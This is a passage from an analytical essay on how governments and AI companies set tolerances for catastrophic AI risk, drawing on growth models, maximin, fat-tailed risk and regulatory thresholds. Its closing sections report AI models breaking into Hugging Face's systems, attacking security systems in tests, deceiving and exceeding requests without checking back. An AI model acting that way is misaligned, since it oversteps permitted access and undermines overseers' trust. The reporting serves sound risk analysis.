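Logarithmic utility made the government more cautious in the 1 percent example, but it makes society more willing to take risks in Jones's model. The catastrophe in the example destroyed wealth, and logarithmic utility magnifies large losses of wealth. In Jones's model the catastrophe is death, which is a fixed loss, while the gains from growth have no limit.

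Longer lives affect the cutoff more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, the cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 29.0 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and people who would otherwise die of cancer have less to lose from a risky technology that might cure it.

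This result depends on treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. As Jones acknowledges, many people would consider extinction much worse, which would lower the cutoffs. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method with growth of 30 percent a year and reach a far more cautious conclusion. The table's first two columns of results come from Jones's model and the last from Growiec and Prettner's. The figures for Jones's model with γ at 1.5 follow from the equation in Jones's paper, which does not report them.

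| Curvature of utility (γ) | Largest acceptable risk, 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | 30% growth, Growiec–Prettner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) or just above | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | Not reported |

Most of the gap comes from an assumption about how far people's consumption already exceeds the level at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner put that level at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. This is roughly average annual consumption in dollars, so the calculation seems to set subsistence at $1 a year. That puts people so close to the maximum possible utility that more wealth adds almost nothing. If consumption today were 100 times subsistence, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 6 percent instead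 of 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5. The 0.28 percent estimate is therefore much less secure than their broader finding that the curvature of utility has an enormous effect on the acceptable risk.

In the same model, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 percent risk of extinction if the only alternative were to give up advanced AI. But if money could remove a 10 percent risk, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove it. So a government could spend heavily on safety and still go ahead with a dangerous technology without contradicting itself.

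Curvature could also explain why company leaders accept risks that the public rejects. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the few people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI may be unusually tolerant of risk, and Jones wonders whether the same is true of entrepreneurs. In Jones's growth model, the value of a year of life also rises with income, so poorer people should accept more danger in return for growth than richer people.

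Some people may oppose AI because they expect others to receive the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that could lose income to AI but cannot buy the founders' stakes and other private shares that would rise in value. If they are risk averse enough, they will veto AI even when the veto is costly and the winners could fully compensate the losers. If they could buy those shares and the veto cost the same, they would let AI development proceed whenever its total gains exceeded its losses.

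These calculations suggest that neglect of AI risk needs explaining at least as much as caution does. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but Jones considers $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of US GDP, easy to justify, which is 2,000 times the 2020 estimate.

Government procedure could produce such neglect even if no official ignored small probabilities. Livermore (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that US agencies analyze the costs and benefits of rules they propose, and a White House office reviews the results. Neither step is required when an agency decides to propose nothing, although Livermore thinks most catastrophic risk arises from inaction.

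### Maximin and its limits

Officials who have no probabilities to put into a cost-benefit analysis could follow maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1 unit if they slow AI and a loss of 90 if they don't. Officials who didn't know the chance of catastrophe and followed maximin would therefore slow AI, without using a reference point or giving losses extra weight.

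But maximin would still recommend slowing if it meant losing 80 units, so most of its defenders set conditions for using it. The philosopher John Rawls gave three: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat has to be realistic.

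Sunstein defends maximin in some cases that Rawls's condition about gains would exclude, where caution means giving up something significant. Officials should compare how much worse the worst case is with how much they would give up to avoid it, and they can often do this roughly without knowing any probabilities. By that standard, maximin is reasonable in the example when slowing means giving up 1 unit and unreasonable when it means giving up 80.

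Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser can assign probabilities to the outcomes. But he thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They can more often say that a chance lies within some range, such as 1 to 5 percent, and following maximin strictly could then lead them to spend enormous sums to prevent something they know is unlikely. A government that followed it for every conceivable catastrophe might spend all its money on the first few. Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up very large gains in health, safety and income.

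In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime case for maximin because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that governments should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing law.

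Tokson overstates the survey evidence by saying that a majority of experts put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 percent or more. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 41 and 51 percent gave estimates that high, depending on the question.

Tokson's defense of the experts' numbers creates a deeper problem for the case for maximin. Tokson argues that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, such as the chance that AI surpasses people and the chance that its goals conflict with theirs. There is some historical evidence to guide each estimate. For example, extinctions of other species have risen to between 100 and 1,000 times their historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. But if such estimates are good enough to show that the danger is substantial, officials can use them in a cost-benefit analysis and do not need maximin.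 Otherwise, Tokson needs another reason to treat AI as a realistic threat. Phillips-Robins makes the same objection to any precautionary rule that applies only to plausible dangers, since deciding what is plausible requires a probability.

Tokson supports a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The bill is easier to defend than the general argument. Its cost was small compared with the possible harm, so Sunstein's version of maximin could support it. A ban on advanced AI would have to meet a much higher standard.

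Uncertainty can also lead to the opposite policy. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules written in advance cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and prefers insurance and compensating victims afterwards. That approach suits harms that people survive, but not human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

### When stopping AI has its own worst case

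Maximin gives clear guidance only if some option rules out the catastrophe. Suppose that slowing AI costs 1 unit and reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the chance of losing 90. The worst outcome of slowing is then a loss of 91, because the government could pay for the precaution and still suffer the disaster. The worst outcome of continuing is a loss of 90, so a government following maximin would not slow AI. Phillips-Robins raises a version of this problem for pandemics, where no policy eliminates the worst case.

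Stopping AI could also allow disasters that AI would have prevented. Phillips-Robins notes that AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity, and cites Sunstein's argument that a precautionary principle cannot determine which possibility to guard against. A government that feared a natural pandemic more than a rogue AI could invoke the principle to speed up development.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligent system might greatly extend their lives. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, but this result depends on counting only people who already exist. In the online version of the paper, Bostrom warns that the analysis omits other important factors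 too.

In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) supports pausing earlier. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk over time, by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development continues, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good. By then the existing model is dangerous, so the risk from it continues during a pause, and researchers have less future risk left to prevent. Both analyses assume decision-makers with consistent preferences, so an official's view of when to pause is weak evidence of whether that official is biased.

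### Fat tails and expected-value sums

Even when officials have probabilities, they may have good reason to be more cautious than a simple expected-value calculation suggests. Many quantities, such as people's heights, cluster around an average, and extreme values almost never occur. Others follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extremes are much more common. Phillips-Robins gives the example of US share prices. If monthly changes between 1871 and 2021 had followed a bell curve, the largest rise would have been around 16 percent, but it was 50.3 percent.

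When a risk has a fat tail, the least likely disasters can account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people, a 0.1 percent chance of one that kills 10 million, and a 0.01 percent chance of one that kills 100 million. Each contributes 10,000 expected deaths. If the probabilities fell more slowly than this, the largest disasters would contribute the most, and an analyst who left them out because they were improbable would miss most of the expected deaths.

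The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much the shape of a probability distribution could matter for climate policy. In the estimates Phillips-Robins describes, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 5 percent chance of warming the planet by more than 5 degrees. Warming above about 6 degrees is very unlikely if the distribution is a bell curve, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than 10 degrees is over 1 percent. Data from ordinary years can't easily show which distribution is correct.

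Weitzman also proved a "dismal theorem": under certain assumptions about risk aversion and uncertainty, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly everything to avoid it. Analysts can keep the expected loss finite by capping the loss at the value of human extinction, but how much society should give up then depends on where they set the cap. Growiec and Prettner's results are similarly sensitive to assumptions, with the acceptable risk changing about twentyfold depending on the assumed level of subsistence.

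Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should start with cost-benefit analysis but should not rely on it alone when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. They should also be able to make a plausible case in words. This requirement can restrain precaution as well as encourage it, because the size of a promised benefit can itself be a reason for doubt. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim that it will save ten.

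### Choices near a point of no return

An agent can behave much as prospect theory predicts simply because some losses are permanent. Chen (2026) shows this in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, using a mathematical model of repeated choices. The agent has a stock of points and chooses a safe or a risky action at each step. If the stock reaches zero, the game ends in an irreversible catastrophe.

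The agent values every point equally, uses the true probabilities and has no reference point. It chooses the action with the highest total of two things: the immediate reward and the value of the position it expects to reach, discounted by 5 percent per step in the main examples. This is the standard rule for making the best sequence of choices, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Chen tested 495 versions of the model, including these:

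| Situation | Safe action | Risky action | Average result of risky action | Best choice near catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | +1 | 65% chance of +24, 35% chance of −30 | +5.1 | Safe |
| Decline | −16 | 40% chance of +30, 60% chance of −50 | −18 | Risky |

In the growth case, the risky action is better on average, but an agent with fewer than 30 points could lose everything and miss future gains, so it takes small safe gains until it can survive a loss. In the decline case, the safe action is better on average, but it would immediately ruin an agent with 16 points or fewer. The risky action gives that agent a 40 percent chance of lasting longer. As in prospect theory, the agent is cautious when conditions are improving and gambles when they are getting worse.

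Chen also calculates a counterpart of loss aversion by dividing the fall in the value of the agent's position after a loss by the rise after a win. When wins and losses are the same size and the chance of winning is 65 percent, the ratio settles at 2.14, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25. The ratio is 1.55 at a 55 percent chance of winning and 4.34 at an 80 percent chance.

The ratio can take many other values, so the closeness of 2.14 to 2.25 is less significant than it looks. These ratios also apply to an agent far from catastrophe, where both the fall and the rise are tiny, and that agent takes the gamble because its average result is better. But a person with a λ of 2.25 would turn down many favorable gambles however safe they were from catastrophe.

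In Chen's model, a catastrophe with no recovery is enough to produce some of the patterns seen in human behavior, but Chen does not claim that the model explains that behavior or that people's loss aversion is rational. The model has no framing effects or probability weighting, and it covers repeated choices with known odds, whereas most experiments on prospect theory involve single gambles. A government that gambles on AI because it expects to be permanently overtaken could be reasoning like Chen's agent in decline, if holding back really would lead to ruin.

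### Observations that could tell bias from reason

The clearest evidence of a framing effect is a choice that changes when only the description changes. An official who follows expected utility, maximin or Chen's rule should make the same decision whether a briefing describes slower AI development as lost growth or as the price of insurance, but under prospect theory the decision could depend on which description the official reads.

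Other changes to the options can also help. The table shows how they affect the most a government would pay under each rule to prevent the catastrophe in the 1 percent example. The prospect theory figures use the 1992 formulas and treat both options as losses.

| What changes | Logarithmic utility | Maximin | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the description | No change | No change | Payment can change |
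| The chance falls from 1% to 0.1% | Pays a tenth as much | Pays the same | Pays about a sixth as much |
| Slowing AI halves the 1% chance instead of removing it | Pays half as much | Pays nothing | Pays about a third as much |

Someone who would pay three times as much to remove a risk as to halve it is probably weighting probabilities, since curvature alone would make full protection worth only about twice as much here. The difference between a tenth and a sixth is harder to detect, given how inconsistent people were in the original experiments. Researchers would also have to ask officials what they believe the probabilities are, because an official who doubts that a policy will halve the risk would pay less for it under any rule.

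A change in choices after a change of wording is good evidence of a framing effect only if the new wording adds no information. Calling one policy the existing approach, for example, tells people that it is already in place. Political incentives can also produce what looks like a framing effect. A minister who privately sees that two descriptions are equivalent may still choose differently in public, because voters will punish a "loss" more than a missed gain. Comparing confidential answers with public decisions could distinguish political incentives from a real framing effect.

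How fast an official wants to move is a poor test of whether they take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers have the strongest incentive to race when they most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rival's safety measures, because they want to finish before someone more careless does.

Researchers could also show officials both descriptions side by side and ask whether they stand by their choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, nobody chose the worse combination of gambles when they could see the totals. An official who changes one of the choices after seeing that the options are identical has probably made a mistake by their own standards. One who keeps both choices may have a reason the researchers left out, such as a belief that public resistance would make a policy described as a loss harder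 to carry out.

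## How governments and companies set thresholds for unacceptable risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators have written down how much risk of disaster they will accept, usually as a probability. A limit like this on the probability and severity of harm is called a risk threshold. Most AI companies instead set capability thresholds, which are abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Companies use capability as a stand-in for risk because it is easier to measure.

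### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). An aircraft exactly at the limit would have one such failure in about 114,000 years of nonstop flight, on average. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours a year, the limit would still allow one such failure every 20 years on average.

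The British nuclear regulator has two limits for the risk that a plant kills a given member of the public. It calls a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". Between these limits is a middle band, similar to those in many other industries, in which operators must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

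US nuclear regulators have safety goals for people living within one mile of a plant and for the population within 50 miles. They use the goals mainly to judge whether plants need new safety requirements, but the goals don't determine every decision.

Many regulators also limit how often accidents may kill a given number of people, because a limit on each person's risk does little to address very large accidents. They plot these limits on an F/N diagram, where N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, the regulator is giving roughly equal weight to each expected death. A steeper line reflects an aversion to catastrophes that most of the experiments described earlier did not find in the public.

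Regulators differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Few regulators seem to have set their limits through systematic cost-benefit analysis. Some looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, but most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

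### A 1 percent tolerance beside these limits

About 40 percent of the US national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 would accept a risk of AI catastrophe above 1 percent. The survey question apparently did not specify a period, so to compare 1 percent with the older limits, we spread it evenly over ten years in the table, which gives 0.1 percent a year.

| Existing limit | Risk it allows over ten years | How many times larger 1% is |
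|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, death of a given person, unacceptable above | 0.1% | 10 |
| UK nuclear, death of a given person, broadly acceptable below | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| US aviation, one aircraft flying nonstop | 0.009% | about 110 |
| UK transport of dangerous substances, 1,000 deaths, unacceptable above | 0.1% | 10 |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels, 1,000 deaths, unacceptable above | 0.000001% | 1 million |

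The gap depends on the period over which the risk is spread. A 1 percent risk of human extinction spread over a century would put each person's annual risk at the British nuclear regulator's upper limit.

The table also understates the gap, because the older limits concern one death, one aircraft or 1,000 deaths, while an AI catastrophe could kill millions. If the British transport limit kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 10 million people would be unacceptable above 1 in 100 million a year. A 1 percent risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 100,000 times higher. This is only an illustration, since the regulators were not considering accidents that large.

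Limits on individual risk lead to a very different conclusion. If a catastrophe that would kill 10 million of the world's eight billion people has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is about 1 in 800,000. That is only slightly above the level that the British nuclear regulator calls broadly acceptable. A government could therefore judge the same AI risk nearly acceptable or far from acceptable, depending on which kind of limit it used.

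A 1 percent tolerance could still be rational. A society might accept more danger from AI than from a chemical tanker because it expects far larger benefits, as Jones's growth model allows. But anyone who defends the 1 percent figure has to argue for those benefits, because it is higher than the risk normally accepted in industry.

### Computing power, capability and risk

Governments have also set limits on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute. Koessler and colleagues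 would use compute only to select models for closer inspection.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best kind of threshold in principle, because they apply directly to the harm society cares about and allow the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons to be compared on the same scale. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They therefore recommend that a company first choose a risk threshold, then work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and test its models mainly for those abilities.

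Suppose a company will accept an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. It believes that ten groups attempt one each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The existing yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000, and a model that doubled each group's chance of success would add about another 1 in 10,000, the most the company will accept. Its capability threshold would therefore be the level of skill at which a model more than doubles an attacker's chances.

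The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of how many groups attempt an attack. If 100 groups try each year, the same risk threshold allows a model to raise each group's chance by only a tenth. Companies cannot learn the number of attackers by testing the model, and governments are more likely than companies to have intelligence about it. An error in the estimate would shift the capability threshold even if the tests of the model were perfect.

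Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a model's ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was. This resembles what Sunstein calls probability neglect, though it need not come from fear. A company that distrusts its probability estimates may reasonably leave them out. Koessler and colleagues warn that the resulting thresholds can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defenses. But without a probability, a company also cannot show that its threshold is strict enough.

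*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes capability thresholds as a compromise between compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, and risk, which is closely related to harm but hard to measure. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, in which a company names an intolerable outcome and tests whether its model could uniquely enable someone to bring it about. The Forum has an interest in limits that its members can meet, but Koessler and colleagues, who worked at an independent research center, made much the same case for capability thresholds eight months earlier.

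When each hazard has its own limit, the total risk allowed grows with the number of limits. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the previous total of 90. An AI company that accepted a 1 percent risk from each of four dangers would accept a total risk of nearly 4 percent, even if it stayed within every individual limit.

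### Who should set the limit

In late 2024, for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. On average, respondents disagreed most that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also disagreed, less strongly, that governments alone should set them (−0.42). They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and next that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

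People in the private sector were less keen than the others on companies notifying an independent public body after a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33). They were also roughly neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), which the others favored (0.70).

That fits the idea that people prefer rules that leave their own organizations more freedom. But only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, and some of them may not have worked for AI developers. Schuett and colleagues also picked out the largest differences from a long list, so some may be due to chance. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and some participants doubted that they are.

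### What laws and company frameworks say

Governments have mostly asked companies to choose their own limits. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the promised safeguards were not ready. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, but they could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors.

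According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify, explain how the thresholds guide their decisions, and justify why this keeps people safe. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, so two signatories could accept very different chances of the same disaster and both comply, provided that each could justify its choice.

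California's SB 53 specifies the size of the harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) but not its probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". If the British transport limit were relaxed in proportion to the smaller number of deaths, an accident that killed 50 people would be unacceptable at a probability above 1 in 500 a year and acceptable below 1 in 50,000. A risk at either level could be described as "material".

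OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for complying with the EU and California rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the framework's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If that is exact, it is narrower than SB 53, because an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would meet only the law's definition. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so the company may apply more than one definition to the same model.

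The Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks that companies had published by late 2025:

| Company | What its thresholds describe | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities related to weapons of mass destruction and to automating AI research | None on the chance of harm |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capabilities in each area of risk | None on the chance of harm |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks | None on the chance of harm |
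| Meta | Whether a model could uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | None on the chance of harm |
| xAI | Scores on specific tests | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test of honesty |

The institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons-related abilities.

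Only xAI set numerical pass marks, and these limit how often a model answers forbidden questions rather than how much risk is acceptable. Answering 1 in 20 of these questions does not mean a 5 percent chance of an attack, because the danger depends on who is asking and how often they try. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The institute also notes that xAI did not connect its pass marks to any particular disaster or safeguard.

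The best-known Western developers had all published thresholds, but none had stated a probability of catastrophe that it would refuse to exceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of training. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those aviation and nuclear companies make, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make one as rigorous for AI.

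### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied its thresholds under pressure in the summer and fall of 2026. In July its AI agents had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the publication on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. The company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It treated uncertainty about the model's capabilities as a reason against release, as a cautious version of maximin would.

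OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows a model with Critical capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and before release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. In a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI published these scores but no pass mark, so outsiders could see that Astra had improved on the earlier model but not how close it had come to failing.

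On September 28, OpenAI confirmed it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that OpenAI saw high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18 that it had held back models, including this one, when it needed more time to meet safety standards, and that demanding stronger evidence slows releases.

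OpenAI's public explanation for judging GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for release concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. OpenAI had judged the original Astra fit for release even though it crossed the Critical capability threshold, so capability alone could not have disqualified its successor. OpenAI also did not announce a probability of catastrophe that GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded. It applied a real limit, but nobody outside the company could have calculated the result beforehand.

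OpenAI may have set its limit relative to Astra. Four weeks earlier it had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. A more deceptive successor would then have counted as a loss, and loss aversion could have made the company stricter with it. This is conjecture. OpenAI could equally have used a fixed standard that Astra met and GPT-6.1 Astra did not, and even a company without loss aversion would have good reason not to replace a safer product with a more deceptive one.

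The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes conclude that its own model has failed, even with money at stake. But it does not show that OpenAI would do the same at a less sensitive time. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, the company had paused its most advanced training the week before, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. OpenAI may also have lost less by waiting because it already had an Astra model ready.

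### Thresholds as reference points

A published threshold could become a reference point, as social norms and aspirations can. If engineers came to see 1 percent as the line between failure and success, they would see cutting extinction risk from 1.1 to 1.0 percent as removing a loss, and cutting it from 1.0 to 0.9 percent as a gain. Under prospect theory's 1992 formulas, they would value the first cut 2.25 times as much as the second, although each prevents eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

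If this is right, teams would work hard to bring a dangerous model just under the threshold but do little to make an acceptable one safer. They might also take more chances when a model is slightly over the threshold, because the theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid a likely loss. For example, an engineer might try an untested fix rather than accept a certain delay.

These predictions are conjectures for AI, and part of the pattern would arise even without loss aversion. If a company may release any model with a risk below 1 percent, further safety work costs money without allowing the company to do anything more, so a manager who cared only about profit would also stop just below the line. To detect a psychological effect, researchers would need to study thresholds that carry no reward or penalty, such as a team's private target, and check whether effort still dropped once the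 team reached them.

So far, the evidence that developers keep their models just below AI thresholds is mostly opinion. In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, some participants warned that companies could easily game compute thresholds, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers could check by counting the models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations and those trained with just over. A cluster below the line would still need careful interpretation, because a developer who uses a more efficient method to avoid regulation may also save money.

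British safety rules include a middle band of risk, below the upper limit, in which an operator still has to keep reducing the risk. Critics call this standard vague and say it can stifle innovation. A regulator who adopted it for AI would also need to know how much each safeguard reduced the risk, which is as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

Another reference point is the baseline from which a company measures the risk it adds. Koessler and colleagues generally favor counting only the increase that a new model causes in existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. Suppose five companies each refuse to add more than 0.25 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If each in turn adds 0.2 points to the risk its rivals have already created, all five stay within their limits, but the total rises by one percentage point.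 Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could become reckless partly because they expect others to be. This can happen without any psychological bias if the baseline moves with every release.

### Estimates by people who gain from passing

Koessler and colleagues argue that a fixed limit makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives the company a stronger reason to find a low risk. Because AI risk estimates are uncertain, they argue, companies have room to reach the result they want. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed shared this concern. The argument is plausible and has wide support, but neither source documents a company that lowered an estimate to stay under a limit.

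Events in August 2026 show how much decisions about AI risk depend on a company's own judgment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Either judgment could have been right, because the companies had different models and safeguards, but outsiders had no shared numerical threshold against which to check both. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

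Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that a model helps with the idea, another the chance that it helps obtain the material, and so on through production and release. No single assessor could easily steer the final figure, but small biases in the same direction would multiply. If five assessors each understated their part by 20 percent, the combined estimate would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the true risk. Outside assessors would help more if they had no reason to err in the same direction as the company.

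Motivated reasoning can also produce estimates that are too high. A safety team that wants more staff, or a company that wants to advertise how powerful its model is, could gain from announcing that a model is near a dangerous threshold. When OpenAI made such an announcement, however, it also delayed research, and it estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Those sacrifices make advertising less likely to be the whole explanation.

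### Revising a limit as it comes near

The evidence that companies change their rules as a model nears a threshold is stronger. On August 18, while Astra was under assessment, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would develop its Preparedness Framework further. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the change to Astra's approach to the critical threshold. The changes OpenAI described made the rules stricter, with more monitoring, tighter isolation from the internet and stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, although revising a rule at that moment can look like an attempt to avoid it.

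OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, and announced four days later that Astra had reached the Critical level. No model had received that rating before. OpenAI was therefore still writing its standard for working safely at that level as it learned that it needed one. By mid-November, less than three months later, EconoTimes was reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra and another new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, both had the Critical cybersecurity rating.

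One explanation for this, from prospect theory, is that people adapt to a new level of danger and judge later models against it. Another is learning, since a company that has built safeguards for one Critical model may reasonably need less time for the next. An outsider would need to know whether the evidence OpenAI demanded for each release stayed as strong as it was for the first to tell these explanations apart. The public ratings do not show this, because "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached.

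Apart from any effect of reference points, competition gives companies a reason to loosen limits. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a remedy in which developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposed measures of progress include perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and other tests. A shared limit would be harder for one company to revise alone, but the proposal left open where the limit should be and how a developer would pass.

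## Testing the explanations on AI policy decisions, 2024 to 2026

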